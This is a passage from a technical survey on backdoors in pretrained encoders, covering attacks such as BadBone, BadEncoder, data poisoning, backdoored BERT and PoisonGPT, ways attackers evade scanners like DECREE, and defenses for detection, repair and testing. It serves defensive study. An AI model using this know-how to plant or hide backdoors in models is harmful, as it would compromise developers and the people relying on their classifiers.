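In *BADBONE*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor in the network that developers use this way. The attacker learns a border just as the developer would, then trains the network to output the target class when both that border and a trigger are present, and repeats both steps. The developer later uses clean data to learn a different border.

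With a ResNet-50, the attack success rate was 98.66% on CIFAR-10, 99.19% on SVHN and 96.92% on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. It was 97.28% with a ResNet-18 when the developer used a patch instead of a border. Freezing every weight therefore does not stop a backdoor from working if the developer can still change the inputs. The result doesn't directly apply to linear probing, which adds no border and replaces the output layer.

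Yang and colleagues say that the trigger has no effect without a prompt, but their evidence is doubtful. When they added the trigger to ImageNet test pictures, 0.10% went to class 1, exactly that class's share of the pictures. They also report that the altered ResNet-50 misclassified 24.16% of the triggered pictures, the same as the clean network to two decimal places. But the altered network's accuracy on ImageNet without the trigger was only 72.03%, an error rate of about 28%, so if both figures are right, adding the trigger made the network more accurate.

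The altered ResNet-50 also did far better at the developer's task, reaching 91.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 compared with 51.58% for the clean network, because the attacker had trained it on similar images. A developer with nothing to compare it with would take the high accuracy as a good sign.

### The access each attacker needs

The attacks differ most in whether the attacker has to get people to use an altered file or only has to place images where a crawler will find them.

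| Attack | What the attacker must do | Data the attacker needs | How the developer trained in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | Publish an altered encoder | Unlabelled images of almost any kind and a few images of the target class | Head only, or zero-shot |
| Carlini and Terzis | Get captioned images into the pretraining set | Ordinary images, captioned with the target class | Zero-shot, or linear head |
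| PoisonedEncoder | Get images into the pretraining set | The chosen pictures and a few images of the target class | Head only |
| CorruptEncoder | Get images into the pretraining set | A few images of the target class | Head only |
| Poison-then-Hide | Publish an altered encoder | Labelled images from a similar task | All layers, with one LoRA test |
| Dormant Backdoor | Publish an altered encoder | A public labelled set such as ImageNet | LoRA, all layers and three other methods |
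| BadBone | Publish an altered network | Labelled images from a similar task and some pretraining images | Visual prompt, all weights frozen |

An attacker who publishes an altered encoder has much more control than one who poisons the pretraining data, and a higher success rate once someone adopts the encoder. A third party can upload a modified copy of a well-known encoder without access to the publisher's systems, but has to persuade developers to use the copy. Poisoning the pretraining data can put a backdoor in a trusted publisher's own encoder, but the attacker must act before pretraining and can't check the result until the encoder is public.

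### Language encoders

Similar attacks exist for text, but most assume that the developer fine-tunes the encoder. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning of the encoder, and also reports measurements taken before fine-tuning. In a backdoored version of BERT, a widely used text encoder, the average similarity between a sentence's vectors with and without the trigger word was 0.08, compared with 0.97 in a clean version. Different sentences containing the trigger had a similarity of 0.99, so the trigger almost replaced the meaning of the text. A head on the frozen encoder would receive these vectors unchanged. According to Jin and colleagues, NeuBA, an earlier attack that also ties triggers to fixed feature vectors, depends on parts of the encoder staying frozen.

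### Laboratory demonstrations and real incidents

Researchers made and tested all the backdoored image encoders described here in their own experiments. The results show that the attacks work under the stated conditions. They do not show whether anyone has put a backdoored image encoder into a public repository, or how common such encoders might be.

The best-known case in a real repository is PoisonGPT, which Zhao and colleagues cite as a supply-chain threat. As a demonstration, Mithril Security altered a language model to spread a false claim and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. This showed that an altered model could be hosted there under a plausible name, but PoisonGPT was a text generator, and no classifier inherited a trigger from it.

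Malicious files that run code when a developer loads them are a separate problem. They attack the developer's computer, and a file scan can find them without any knowledge of the model. A backdoor in the weights contains no code, so the same scan can't tell the file from a clean one.

An absence of confirmed cases is not reassuring, because such backdoors are easy to make and hard to notice. Jin and colleagues needed between half an hour and six hours on one graphics card for each complete attack, and Yang and colleagues needed about 11.5 hours. The altered encoders kept their accuracy on clean data, so a developer who tested only that would have had no reason to report anything.

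## Choosing, checking and repairing an encoder from outside

A downloaded encoder can be compromised and still have high accuracy on clean data. Besides measuring accuracy, a developer can check where the file came from, search the encoder for a backdoor, and retrain the parts that look suspect. Checking the origin comes first because it takes almost no effort and rules out the easiest attack, which is distributing a modified copy.

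### Where the file came from

The safest source is the original publisher's account on a model-sharing site, which the developer should reach through a link on the publisher's website. Searching the sharing site by name can lead to someone else's copy.

A *checksum* is a short string computed from every byte of a file. If the downloaded file's checksum matches the publisher's, the download is almost certainly identical to the publisher's file. The publisher's checksum has to come from a source the uploader doesn't control, because anyone who alters an encoder can post the altered file's checksum next to the download.

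A *digital signature* is harder to fake. The publisher creates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed this exact file, but the developer still has to confirm that the public key belongs to the publisher.

Neither check shows that the pretraining data was clean. The publisher may have trained on poisoned images without knowing it, or could deliberately sign a backdoored file.

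Many copies differ from the original for legitimate reasons. Converting only the file format changes the checksum but not the weights, so the developer can load both versions and compare the weights directly. Comparing accuracy or feature vectors on ordinary images is not enough, because BadEncoder keeps both close to those of the clean encoder. A copy stored at lower numerical precision has slightly different weights throughout, so it is safer for the developer to download the original and convert it.

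Documentation of the pretraining data helps the developer judge who could have tampered with it. For example, an outsider can post a picture on a public website much more easily than add a scan to a hospital's archive. But a description of a web-scale collection can't show that every image was harmless. Even if the documentation lists every image's web address, the image at an address may change after someone compiles the list. A checksum for each image would let the developer detect such a change, but it wouldn't show whether the original image was poisoned.

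The developer should also keep the checked file and load that copy from then on, because a script that always fetches the latest version could replace it with an unchecked one.

### Searching the encoder for a trigger

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) introduced DECREE, which searches an encoder for a backdoor without labels or a finished classifier. It relies on the way attacks such as BadEncoder make the embeddings of images with the trigger cluster tightly. In one backdoored encoder, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images was 0.24 without the trigger and 0.99 with it. In a clean encoder, the same trigger raised the average only from 0.22 to 0.29.

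The developer doesn't know the trigger, so DECREE looks for the smallest pattern that has this effect. Let $t$ be a pattern the size of an image, and let $m$ be a mask that gives each pixel a value between 0 (keep the original pixel) and 1 (replace it with the pattern). Stamping the pattern on image $x_p$ gives

$$x_p' = (1-m)\odot x_p + m\odot t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For a batch of $N$ images and an encoder $g$, DECREE adjusts $m$ and $t$ to solve

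$$\min_{m,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} s\big(g(x_p'),\,g(x_q')\big) > 0.99,$$

where $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values and $s$ is the cosine similarity. (The paper defines the mask the other way round, which would make the search enlarge the trigger, but its description and results make the intention clear.)

Some pattern always satisfies the constraint, because covering every image completely makes them all identical. A clean encoder usually needs a pattern that covers much of the image, while a backdoored encoder needs only a small one. DECREE divides the size of the mask by its largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1. For a 32 × 32 image, this threshold is equivalent to replacing about 102 of the 1,024 pixels. When the real trigger was a white square covering 9.8% of the image,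 the search found patterns of about 3.7%. Feng and colleagues think the encoder had learned to respond to only part of the square.

In tests on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders, DECREE wrongly flagged two clean encoders and missed three backdoored ones. All three misses were CLIP encoders whose attacker had tied the trigger to captions, which gave the triggered images several targets and made them cluster less tightly.

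When backdoors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose one public encoder in 1,000 has a backdoor. At these rates, scanning 1,000 encoders would flag about 18 clean ones along with the backdoored one, so only about 5% of alarms would be correct. An alarm is a good reason to choose another encoder, but it doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the first.

DECREE needs the encoder's weights and some unlabelled images. Feng and colleagues normally used 1,000 images, but 50 gave almost the same result in one test. The images don't have to come from the pretraining data, since STL-10 images also worked for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds for two small networks.

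All 444 encoders were ResNets, and many were closely related. The main DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 encoders are vision transformers, so a developer should first run the scan on trusted encoders of the same type to see whether 0.1 is a sensible threshold.

### Backdoors that the scan misses

DECREE works best when the trigger is a small patch and the attack almost always succeeds. It missed CTRL, which hides a faint trigger in the fine detail of the whole image. It also missed SSLBackdoor, which puts a patch on pretraining images of one category, although that attack succeeded less than 10% of the time in Feng and colleagues' test. Hou, Li and Yao (2024) found in *DeDe* that DECREE also missed DRUPE, which spreads out the features of triggered images.

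An attacker who knows about DECREE can also train the encoder to give triggered images less similar embeddings. In Feng and colleagues' test, this raised the pattern size to 0.14, above the threshold, but lowered attack success from 99.7% to 69.9%. They take the drop as evidence that evasion is difficult, but an undetected attack that works 70% of the time is still very dangerous for a traffic-sign classifier.

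The dormant backdoors described earlier may escape as well, because DECREE may find no unusually small pattern in the encoder as published.

Scanners designed for finished classifiers don't reliably detect backdoors that come from an encoder. Neural Cleanse searches for a small trigger for each class and flags the model if one class needs a much smaller trigger than the others. MNTD trains a separate model to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. Jia and colleagues found that neither detected BadEncoder.

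Feng and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse could detect a backdoor in an encoder if the classifier's classes included the attacker's target. With an SVHN classifier, which included the target, the anomaly score was 2.18, just above the detection threshold of 2. With STL-10 and GTSRB classifiers on the same encoder, the scores were 1.23 and 1.49. An encoder that passes the test with one task's classifier may therefore still have a backdoor that affects another task.

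Adapting MNTD to encoders would also take too much computing time for most developers. Feng and colleagues estimate that it would need 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored encoders as training examples. At 48 hours each, producing the backdoored ones alone would take one machine about 11 years.

### Checking inputs as they arrive

A developer who can't rule out a backdoor in the encoder can check each new input for signs that one is active.

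DeDe trains a decoder, a network that reconstructs an image from its feature vector. The decoder also receives about 10% of the image during training, but only about 1% during use, so it then has to rely mostly on the features. If a trigger gives a picture of a cat the feature vector of an aeroplane, the decoder will probably produce something like an aeroplane or a blur, and either will differ greatly from the cat. DeDe flags the input if the squared difference is more than 1.5 times the average in training.

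Training the decoder requires unlabelled images, which can come from another source and may include a small amount of poisoned data. The encoder stays frozen throughout. Training on 50,000 small images took 71 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Hou and colleagues' main results probably overstate how well DeDe would work in practice. They tested it on data in which half of the inputs had the trigger. For all five attacks, the detection and false-alarm rates add up to almost exactly 100%, which happens when a detector flags half of such a test set. A real developer doesn't know what share of inputs has the trigger, so wouldn't know how many to flag. The table below uses results from Hou and colleagues' more realistic test, in which 1% of inputs had the trigger.

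Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, propose a detector that needs only the encoder and the input itself. (This is a different team from the one that developed DBD.) BackdoorIDS works in four steps:

1. Divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid and cover the cells one by one in random order, until about three quarters of the image is hidden.
2. Compute the feature vector of every partly covered version.
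3. Average the cosine distances between the first five vectors, and multiply the result by a constant to get a radius.
4. Group all the vectors, treating those within the radius as neighbours, and flag the input if they don't form a single group.

A working trigger dominates the feature vector, so covering other parts of the image changes the vector little at first. Suppose the first five vectors are 0.001 apart on average and the constant is 5, which gives a radius of 0.005. When the mask covers enough of the trigger to stop it working, the vector might jump by 0.5, which is well outside the radius, so the vectors split into two groups. A clean image's vector changes more at the start but more smoothly afterwards. If its first five vectors are 0.02 apart, the radius is 0.1, and later steps of about 0.02 stay within it.

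Huang and colleagues compared BackdoorIDS with DeDe. Among the attacks tested, BadCLIP puts an optimized patch in the centre of the image, and BadVision spreads an optimized pattern over the whole image to attack the encoder in LLaVA, a system that describes pictures. Each cell gives the percentage of triggered inputs detected, then the percentage of clean inputs wrongly flagged. In both tests of DeDe, its decoder was trained on STL-10.

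| Attack | DeDe, its developers' test | DeDe, BackdoorIDS team's test | BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 96.5 / 8.2 | 89.0 / 18.5 | 95.8 / 17.4 |
| DRUPE | 95.5 / 8.3 | 69.9 / 20.9 | 82.8 / 19.2 |
| CTRL | 81.0 / 19.3 | – | – |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 88.0 / 19.3 | 55.1 / 28.0 | 95.8 / 25.8 |
| BadVision | – | 7.0 / 29.7 | 97.0 / 23.8 |

DeDe did much worse when the second team tested it. The test images differed, and a decoder trained on STL-10 photographs may reconstruct house numbers or traffic signs poorly. The BackdoorIDS figures come from its own developers, so they too could drop in an independent test.

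False alarms are a serious problem for both detectors. If 100 of 100,000 inputs contained a BadEncoder trigger, BackdoorIDS would catch about 96 of them but also flag about 17,400 clean inputs. When Huang and colleagues counted every flagged clean image as an error, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 65.7% for BadEncoder and from 75.0% to 56.0% for DRUPE. Attack success fell to 4.5% for BadEncoder and 7.6% for DRUPE.

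A coarser grid may be a better choice. With 8 × 8 cells, false alarms for BadCLIP on the vision transformer fell from 25.8% to 6.7%, while detection fell from 95.8% to 86.4%. BackdoorIDS also stopped detecting this attack on heavily compressed images.

Checking each input takes nearly 200 passes through the encoder. These can run in parallel, and on a fast graphics card a check took 0.03 seconds for small images and 0.2 seconds for CLIP. The extra computation continues for as long as the classifier is in use, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues left such detectors out of their main comparison.

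Huang and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knows about BackdoorIDS. A trigger whose effect fades gradually as the mask covers it might not cause the sudden jump that the method detects. The method would probably also miss many triggers that a head has learned from poisoned labels on a clean encoder, because these triggers can work without dominating the feature vector.

### Copying the encoder without its backdoor

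The goal of repair is to remove the encoder's response to the trigger while keeping its useful features. One approach is *distillation*, which trains a new encoder (the student) to reproduce the old one's feature vectors on clean images. Because these images don't contain the trigger, the student has less opportunity to learn the backdoor.

*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) describes a more selective version. The method uses mutual information, a measure of how much information one quantity gives about another, to estimate which layers of the old encoder hold the useful knowledge. It then trains a randomly initialized student to copy mainly from those layers. Because the student starts from random weights, it doesn't inherit the backdoor directly, but it could still learn part of it from the features it copies.

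Both methods need clean images and enough computing power to train a whole encoder. Zhang and colleagues tested SSL-Distillation, which they say was the only publicly available distillation method, so their results don't cover the mutual-information version.

### Replacing the suspect channels

Zhang and colleagues' own repair method changes only part of the encoder. It works on *channels*, the separate filters in each layer that respond to different patterns. It first needs a trusted part of the labelled data, which the developer can select as described earlier. The repair then has four steps:

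1. **Unlearn.** Make the classifier worse on the whole labelled set by changing only the encoder's normalization layers, which rescale the channels' outputs and usually hold less than 1% of the weights.
2. **Recover.** Give every channel a multiplier between 0 and 1, starting at 1. Adjust only these multipliers to restore accuracy on the trusted images.
3. **Filter.** Return to the original encoder. In each layer, keep the roughly 90% of channels with the highest multipliers and treat the rest as suspect.
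4. **Retrain.** Give the suspect channels new random weights, and train them together with a new head on trusted data.

The recovery step gives higher multipliers to channels that help with the real task. A channel that mainly responds to the trigger does little to restore accuracy on clean images, so it should end up with a low multiplier. The defender therefore doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like.

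The table shows results for backdoored encoders with clean labelled data. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, in percent. Distillation and filtering used the same 20% of the labelled set.

| Attack and task | No repair | Distillation | Suspect channels removed, new head only | Suspect channels retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, STL-10 | 76.6 / 98.5 | 54.5 / 3.5 | 64.5 / 0.0 | 76.3 / 0.9 |
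| BadEncoder, GTSRB | 80.8 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 1.6 | 63.7 / 1.1 | 90.1 / 0.4 |
| BadEncoder, SVHN | 65.4 / 97.6 | 71.8 / 32.3 | 64.6 / 3.5 | 92.2 / 2.8 |
| DRUPE, GTSRB | 76.4 / 98.1 | 61.8 / 0.5 | 63.5 / 2.3 | 90.8 / 0.0 |
| DRUPE, SVHN | 73.0 / 92.7 | 72.8 / 50.1 | 74.1 / 5.2 | 92.2 / 2.8 |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 | 75.3 / 44.9 | 62.4 / 1.7 | 50.8 / 2.5 | 62.4 / 0.7 |
| CorruptEncoder, ImageNet-10 | 82.4 / 58.5 | 69.6 / 4.7 | 63.6 / 2.6 | 84.5 / 0.4 |

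Removing the suspect channels was enough to stop most of the attacks, but it usually reduced accuracy sharply. Accuracy fell by 17 points under BadEncoder on GTSRB. Distillation also reduced accuracy in most cases and left much of the backdoor working on SVHN.

Retraining the suspect channels raised accuracy on GTSRB and SVHN well above that of the unrepaired encoder. The gain probably comes from adapting the encoder to traffic signs and digits, which it had not seen in pretraining, so it doesn't measure how well the repair preserved the old features. It also didn't happen everywhere: accuracy under CTRL stayed 13 points lower. (The two retrained SVHN results match to two decimal places, so one may be a copying error.)

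Zhang and colleagues also tested their full procedure, including data selection and gradual retraining, against two independent attackers with different triggers. In one test on GTSRB, BadEncoder poisoned the encoder and Adap-Blend poisoned the labelled data. Attack success fell from 99.1% to 1.1% for the encoder's trigger and from 54.5% to 5.1% for the dataset's trigger, while accuracy rose from 68.6% to 85.6%. In a CIFAR-10 test with BadEncoder and the blended attack, attack success for the dataset's trigger fell from 72.0% to 5.0%, but accuracy dropped from 70.3% to 62.7%.

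### What repair gives up

Repair changes the encoder, so the developer loses some of the benefits of freezing it. Feature vectors stored before the repair are no longer valid. Retraining the channels also requires passing images through the encoder and calculating gradients inside it, which takes more memory than training a head on stored features. An encoder retrained for traffic signs may no longer be suitable for sharing with classifiers for other tasks.

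Retraining channels also lets the labels influence the features again. If poisoned examples get into the trusted set, the retrained channels can learn to respond to the trigger. Removing the suspect channels and training only a new head reduces this risk, because the labels then influence which channels remain but not their weights. The table shows how much this can reduce accuracy.

For ordinary photographs, replacing a suspect encoder will usually be easier than repairing it. Repair makes more sense when the encoder was pretrained on unusual images and has no good substitute.

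### Deciding what to trust

For most developers, the practical choice will be a public encoder from its original publisher, with a matching checksum and a backdoor scan that finds nothing. They still have to trust the publisher and the pretraining data, because the scan misses some backdoors.

Using several encoders, each with its own head, reduces dependence on any one of them. If one of three encoders has a backdoor, the other two can outvote it, or, under the stricter rule described earlier, the system can send inputs to a person when the heads disagree. A single head on the joined features loses this protection, because a large enough shift in the backdoored encoder's features could outweigh those of the other two.

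The encoders need to come from different publishers and, as far as possible, have different pretraining data. Three encoders trained on the same web crawl could all have learned from the same poisoned images.

Training an encoder in-house removes the need to trust an outside publisher, but it has the drawback described earlier. The encoder is only as trustworthy as the images, code and machines that the developer uses to train it.

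| Choice | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|
| Vetted public encoder | The publisher, its pretraining data, and the scan's ability to find any backdoor |
| Several independent encoders, majority vote of three | At least two of the encoders, and that they don't share a poisoned source |
| Several independent encoders, all must agree | At least one of the encoders, and the person who reviews disagreements |
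| In-house encoder trained from scratch | The image sources, the training code, and the people and machines involved |

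## Testing the finished classifier before relying on it

A head can learn a trigger even when the encoder is sound. Published attack success rates for such heads range from about 5% to more than 90%, so a developer has to measure the rate for their own encoder, head and task. They can do this by poisoning a copy of some trusted data, training a head on it the same way they plan to train the real one, and measuring how often the trigger works.

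This exercise tests the training procedure, but the deployed classifier will have learned from the suspect data, which may contain a trigger the developer has never seen.

### Poisoning one's own data

The developer first splits the trusted images into a training part and a test part. With a frozen encoder, the rest takes little computing:

1. Run the encoder over both parts and store the feature vectors.
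2. Add a trigger to every image, run the encoder again and store those vectors too. Repeat for each trigger.
3. Pick training images at random and swap their clean vectors for the triggered ones. For a dirty-label attack, pick them from other classes and change their labels to the target class. For a clean-label attack, pick them from the target class and keep the labels.
4. Train the head with the loss, weight penalty and filtering intended for real use.
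5. Measure clean accuracy and attack success on the test part, then delete the head.

Testing every combination of six triggers, four poison rates, ten random choices of images and two kinds of head requires training 480 heads, but the encoder runs over the data only seven times. DBD doesn't have this advantage because it needs a new encoder for each new poisoned set.

The triggers should be of different kinds, and a reasonable set has a small patch, a larger sticker or logo, a faint picture over the whole image, a warp and a clean-label pattern. The developer can poison 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of the whole training set, the rates used in *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and reran 15 of the methods. A clean-label attack often can't reach the higher rates, because the attacker runs out of images in the target class. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes,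 so poisoning an entire class reaches only 1%.

The tests should also vary the target class. Huang and colleagues used class 3 throughout their main tests, while *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) averaged its results over ten pairs of target class and trigger. The tests should include a rare class, since a few poisoned images make up a large share of that class.

A developer with few trusted images can plant the test poison in a copy of the suspect data instead. Any real poison is then present both with and without the test trigger, so the comparison still works. The test images must still have trustworthy labels.

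### Comparing heads and fine-tuning on the same encoder

A low attack success rate could have causes other than freezing the encoder, so the developer trains three classifiers on each poisoned set, all starting from the same pretrained encoder. Two keep the encoder frozen, one with a linear head and the other with an MLP head, and the third has every weight fine-tuned. A network trained from scratch is a poorer comparison because it also lacks the pretraining, which may itself affect how easily the classifier learns the trigger.

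If the fine-tuned model learns the trigger but neither head on the frozen encoder does, freezing probably blocked the attack. If only the linear head resists the trigger, the features contain it in a form a single layer can't use. If all three models learn the trigger, freezing gives little protection against it. If none does, the attack may be too weak to test the defense.

A common mistake is to test a defense against an attack that rarely succeeds even without one, which makes any defense look excellent. The distortion in the WaNet attack, for example, depends on the size of a control grid. When Huang and colleagues tested WaNet on ImageNet images against a network with no defense, it succeeded 6.87% of the time at the default grid size of 4 and 96.22% of the time at a size of 224.

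*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) found the same problem with attacks on encoders. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 pretraining images poisoned, the success rates of CorruptEncoder and PoisonedEncoder never rose above the 10% expected by chance, although CorruptEncoder's creators had reported over 90%. PoisonedEncoder was not designed to use a trigger, so its failure is less surprising. The developer should get the attack to work on at least one undefended classifier before crediting the defense with a low success rate.

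The comparison also needs clean accuracy for all three classifiers, because fine-tuning can improve accuracy while strengthening the backdoor. *SCOUT* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning of text classifiers raised average clean accuracy by 6.3 points over LoRA but also made the classifiers more susceptible to backdoors.

The developer should choose each classifier's settings using clean accuracy and some of the triggers, and keep the other triggers for the final test. Huang and colleagues tuned two rival defenses by picking the settings that maximized clean accuracy minus attack success. This gave those defenses an advantage, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success and so can't tune this way.

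### Reading an attack success rate

Huang and colleagues' result for BadNets, 5.20% with a linear head on a frozen encoder, shows how much a single figure leaves open. Krizhevsky, who collected CIFAR-10 with two colleagues, put exactly 1,000 images of each class in the test set. That leaves 9,000 outside the target class, so the head assigned the target class to 468 triggered images. The 95% interval extends

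$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.052\times0.948}{9{,}000}}\approx0.0046,$$

or about half a percentage point, either way.

The head also misclassified 17.75% of ordinary images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 2% of the 9,000 images, or 177, would land in the target class even without a backdoor. This suggests the trigger accounts for roughly three points of the 5.2%.

But errors are rarely spread evenly. Class 3 is "cat", according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CIFAR-10*. A weak classifier probably mistakes dogs for cats much more often than it does trucks. If it labelled a fifth of the 1,000 dogs as cats, the dogs alone would add 2.2 points to the percentage of non-cat images labelled "cat".

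The developer can replace this guess with a measurement by classifying the same 9,000 images without the trigger. Let $n_+$ be the number that receive the target class only with the trigger, $n_-$ the number that receive it only without, and $n$ the total. The trigger's effect, with its 95% interval, is

$$\frac{n_+-n_-}{n}\;\pm\;\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{n_++n_--\frac{(n_+-n_-)^2}{n}}.$$

Here are two invented cases with the same attack success rate of 5.2%:

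| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Target class with the trigger | 468 | 468 |
| Target class without the trigger | 180 | 430 |
| Only with the trigger, $n_+$ | 318 | 68 |
| Only without the trigger, $n_-$ | 30 | 30 |
| Effect of the trigger, in points | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| 95% interval, in points | 2.8 to 3.6 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

In case A, the trigger causes most of the errors. In case B, the head labels many images "cat" whether or not they contain the trigger, which might happen if the attacker relabelled thousands of training images as "cat". The two faults need different remedies.

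Measuring without the trigger matters even more when accuracy is low. Huang and colleagues also tested DPSGD, a defense that adds noise during training. As they increased the noise, clean accuracy under BadNets fell from 44% to 40% and then 35%, while attack success rose from 15% to 21% and then 32%. The published figures don't show whether the backdoor grew stronger or the failing classifier sent more of its errors to the target class.

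An average over all classes can also hide a trigger that works on only one class. If a classifier has 43 equally common classes and the trigger turns every stop sign into a speed-limit sign but affects nothing else, the overall attack success rate rises by only about 2.4 points. The developer should also report the rate for each original class.

### Repeating the training

The intervals above reflect only the variation from the choice of test images. A second training run may give a quite different result. This may be why Zhang and colleagues' results without a defense for the blended attack on traffic signs range from 83% to 92%, although the experiments appear to share a set-up. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but attack success varied widely for more than half.

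Each repeat of the test should use a different random seed to choose which images the developer poisons. With a linear head and a weight penalty, changing only the starting weights produces nearly the same head each time, so ten such runs would agree closely but test little. If the developer also trains the encoder, the seed for that training should vary too.

Suppose a run counts as a failure when the trigger's effect exceeds two points. If $m$ independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as $1-0.05^{1/m}$, at 95% confidence. That is 26% for ten runs and 3% for a hundred. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* trained 32 models for each setting, using about 10,000 GPU hours for three poison rates. A developer with stored features can train a hundred heads much more easily. The report should give the worst run along with the average and the spread,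 because the developer will deploy one classifier.

### Testing an attacker who knows the encoder

If the encoder is public, a tester should use its weights to fit at least one trigger to it. The tester should state how much each pixel may change, because a result for a pattern that replaces the whole image is weak evidence about a small sticker.

A fitted trigger can fool a classifier trained only on clean data. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) fitted faint patterns to several networks and tried them on another classifier. The patterns succeeded on 41% to 76% of inputs when the classifier's training data were clean, and on 82% to 97% when 1% of the data were poisoned. Someone who saw only the second result would blame the poison for errors that the pattern mostly causes by itself.

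The remedy is a second head, trained on the same data without the test poison. Let $a$ be the share of images from other classes that get the target class with the trigger, and $b$ the share without it. The effect of the poison is then

$$(a_{\text{poisoned}}-b_{\text{poisoned}})-(a_{\text{clean}}-b_{\text{clean}}).$$

If the poisoned head scores 90% and 4%, the gap is 86 points. If the clean head scores 60% and 2%, the gap is 58 points, so poisoning adds $86-58=28$ points. The other 58 points would remain even if the developer removed every poisoned example.

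The tester should also include a hidden-trigger poison. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) predicted that this attack would weaken if the developer fine-tuned more layers, so a linear probe on a frozen encoder could do worse against it than a fine-tuned network. Testing only standard patch attacks would miss this disadvantage.

### Common practices that mislead

Abad and colleagues reviewed papers from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus two widely used older defenses. Their counts show how often published tests omit something a developer needs.

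| Practice in the reviewed papers | Count | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Testing on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | Over 73% | Results on tiny images with ten classes may not carry over |
| Testing on the full ImageNet | About 20% | Some defenses fail or run out of time on large datasets |
| Testing an attacker who adapts to the defense | About 58% | Standard triggers may miss a weakness specific to the defense |
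| Reporting clean accuracy | About 48% at AI conferences, 39% at security conferences | A ruined classifier can have a low attack success rate |
| Measuring how noticeable the attack is | 9 of 183 papers | Several similar, visible triggers count as a broad test |
| Reporting running time | About 5% | The defense may be too slow to use |

The first count is ambiguous. According to the review's introduction, these defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but according to its conclusion, they were tested only on those datasets, which is a much stronger criticism.

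In the reruns on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the training set poisoned, one defense, AIBD, had an average attack success rate of 0.0%. Its average clean accuracy was only 3.5%, so the classifier was useless, which the attack success rate alone would not have shown. Accuracy was about the same, 3.6%, when there was no poison. A developer should therefore run every training method on clean data too, and compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary head.

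A defense's results on one dataset, good or bad, were a poor predictor of its results on another. Meta-Sift, which selects training images that are likely to be clean, reached only 12.6% accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100. On the full ImageNet, it kept about 71% accuracy and held attack success below 1%, while most other methods failed. A classifier that resists a sophisticated attack may still be vulnerable to a simple one such as BadNets, so the test should include BadNets even though it is old.

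Abad and colleagues ran every defense at its default settings, which probably made some look worse than they would after tuning. They did not rerun DBD. Huang and colleagues avoided several of the faults by reporting clean accuracy, using an ImageNet subset and trying an adaptive attacker, but their tables don't show the spread over repeated runs.

### Signs of failure

| Sign | Likely cause | Where to go back to |
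|---|---|---|
| All three classifiers resist the trigger | The attack is too weak | The attack's settings, until it works on an undefended classifier |
| Clean accuracy is far below that of fine-tuning | The frozen features lack information the task needs | The choice of encoder |
| The linear head responds to the trigger | The trigger shifts the features consistently | The encoder, the weight penalty or the selection of training data |
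| Only the MLP head responds | The head is too flexible | A linear head |
| The target class is too common even without the trigger | Relabelled images or unequal class sizes | The loss and the label checks |
| A head trained on clean labels responds to an ordinary patch | An encoder backdoor, or a patch that hides or imitates an object | Inspection of the encoder, then a test with the patch elsewhere in the image |
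| Only the trigger fitted to the encoder works | The attacker benefits from having the weights | Private weights, or several encoders that must agree |
| Results vary widely between runs | The outcome depends on which images are poisoned | More runs, then data selection or voting |

After these tests, the developer trains the real head on the suspect data and runs the same measurements on the trusted test images. If the head mislabels many more images as one class than it did in the tests on clean data, that class's training images need closer inspection. A normal result doesn't show that the classifier is safe, because the test images don't contain the attacker's trigger.

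### Triggers that nobody tried

A trigger doesn't have to be a visible pattern. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of the input as the trigger for a language model, and the attack's success rate approached 100% with about 5% of the training data poisoned. A tester who inserted suspicious words into sentences of ordinary length would have missed this trigger. In images, a similar trigger might be an unusual aspect ratio, one camera's colour cast, or two ordinary objects in the same picture.

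Testing more triggers helps, but passing with 50 of them doesn't put a statistical limit on the risk from the next one. The formula for repeated runs assumes random, independent trials, whereas an attacker can choose a trigger the tester left out. The voting methods with proven guarantees avoid this problem for poisoned labelled data because their guarantees hold for any trigger, provided the number of poisoned examples stays within a certain limit and the encoder is sound.

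The developer should keep the trusted images and a list of the triggers, poison rates and target classes used in the test. To test a new trigger or attack later, the developer then only has to run the frozen encoder over those images once more and train a new batch of heads.
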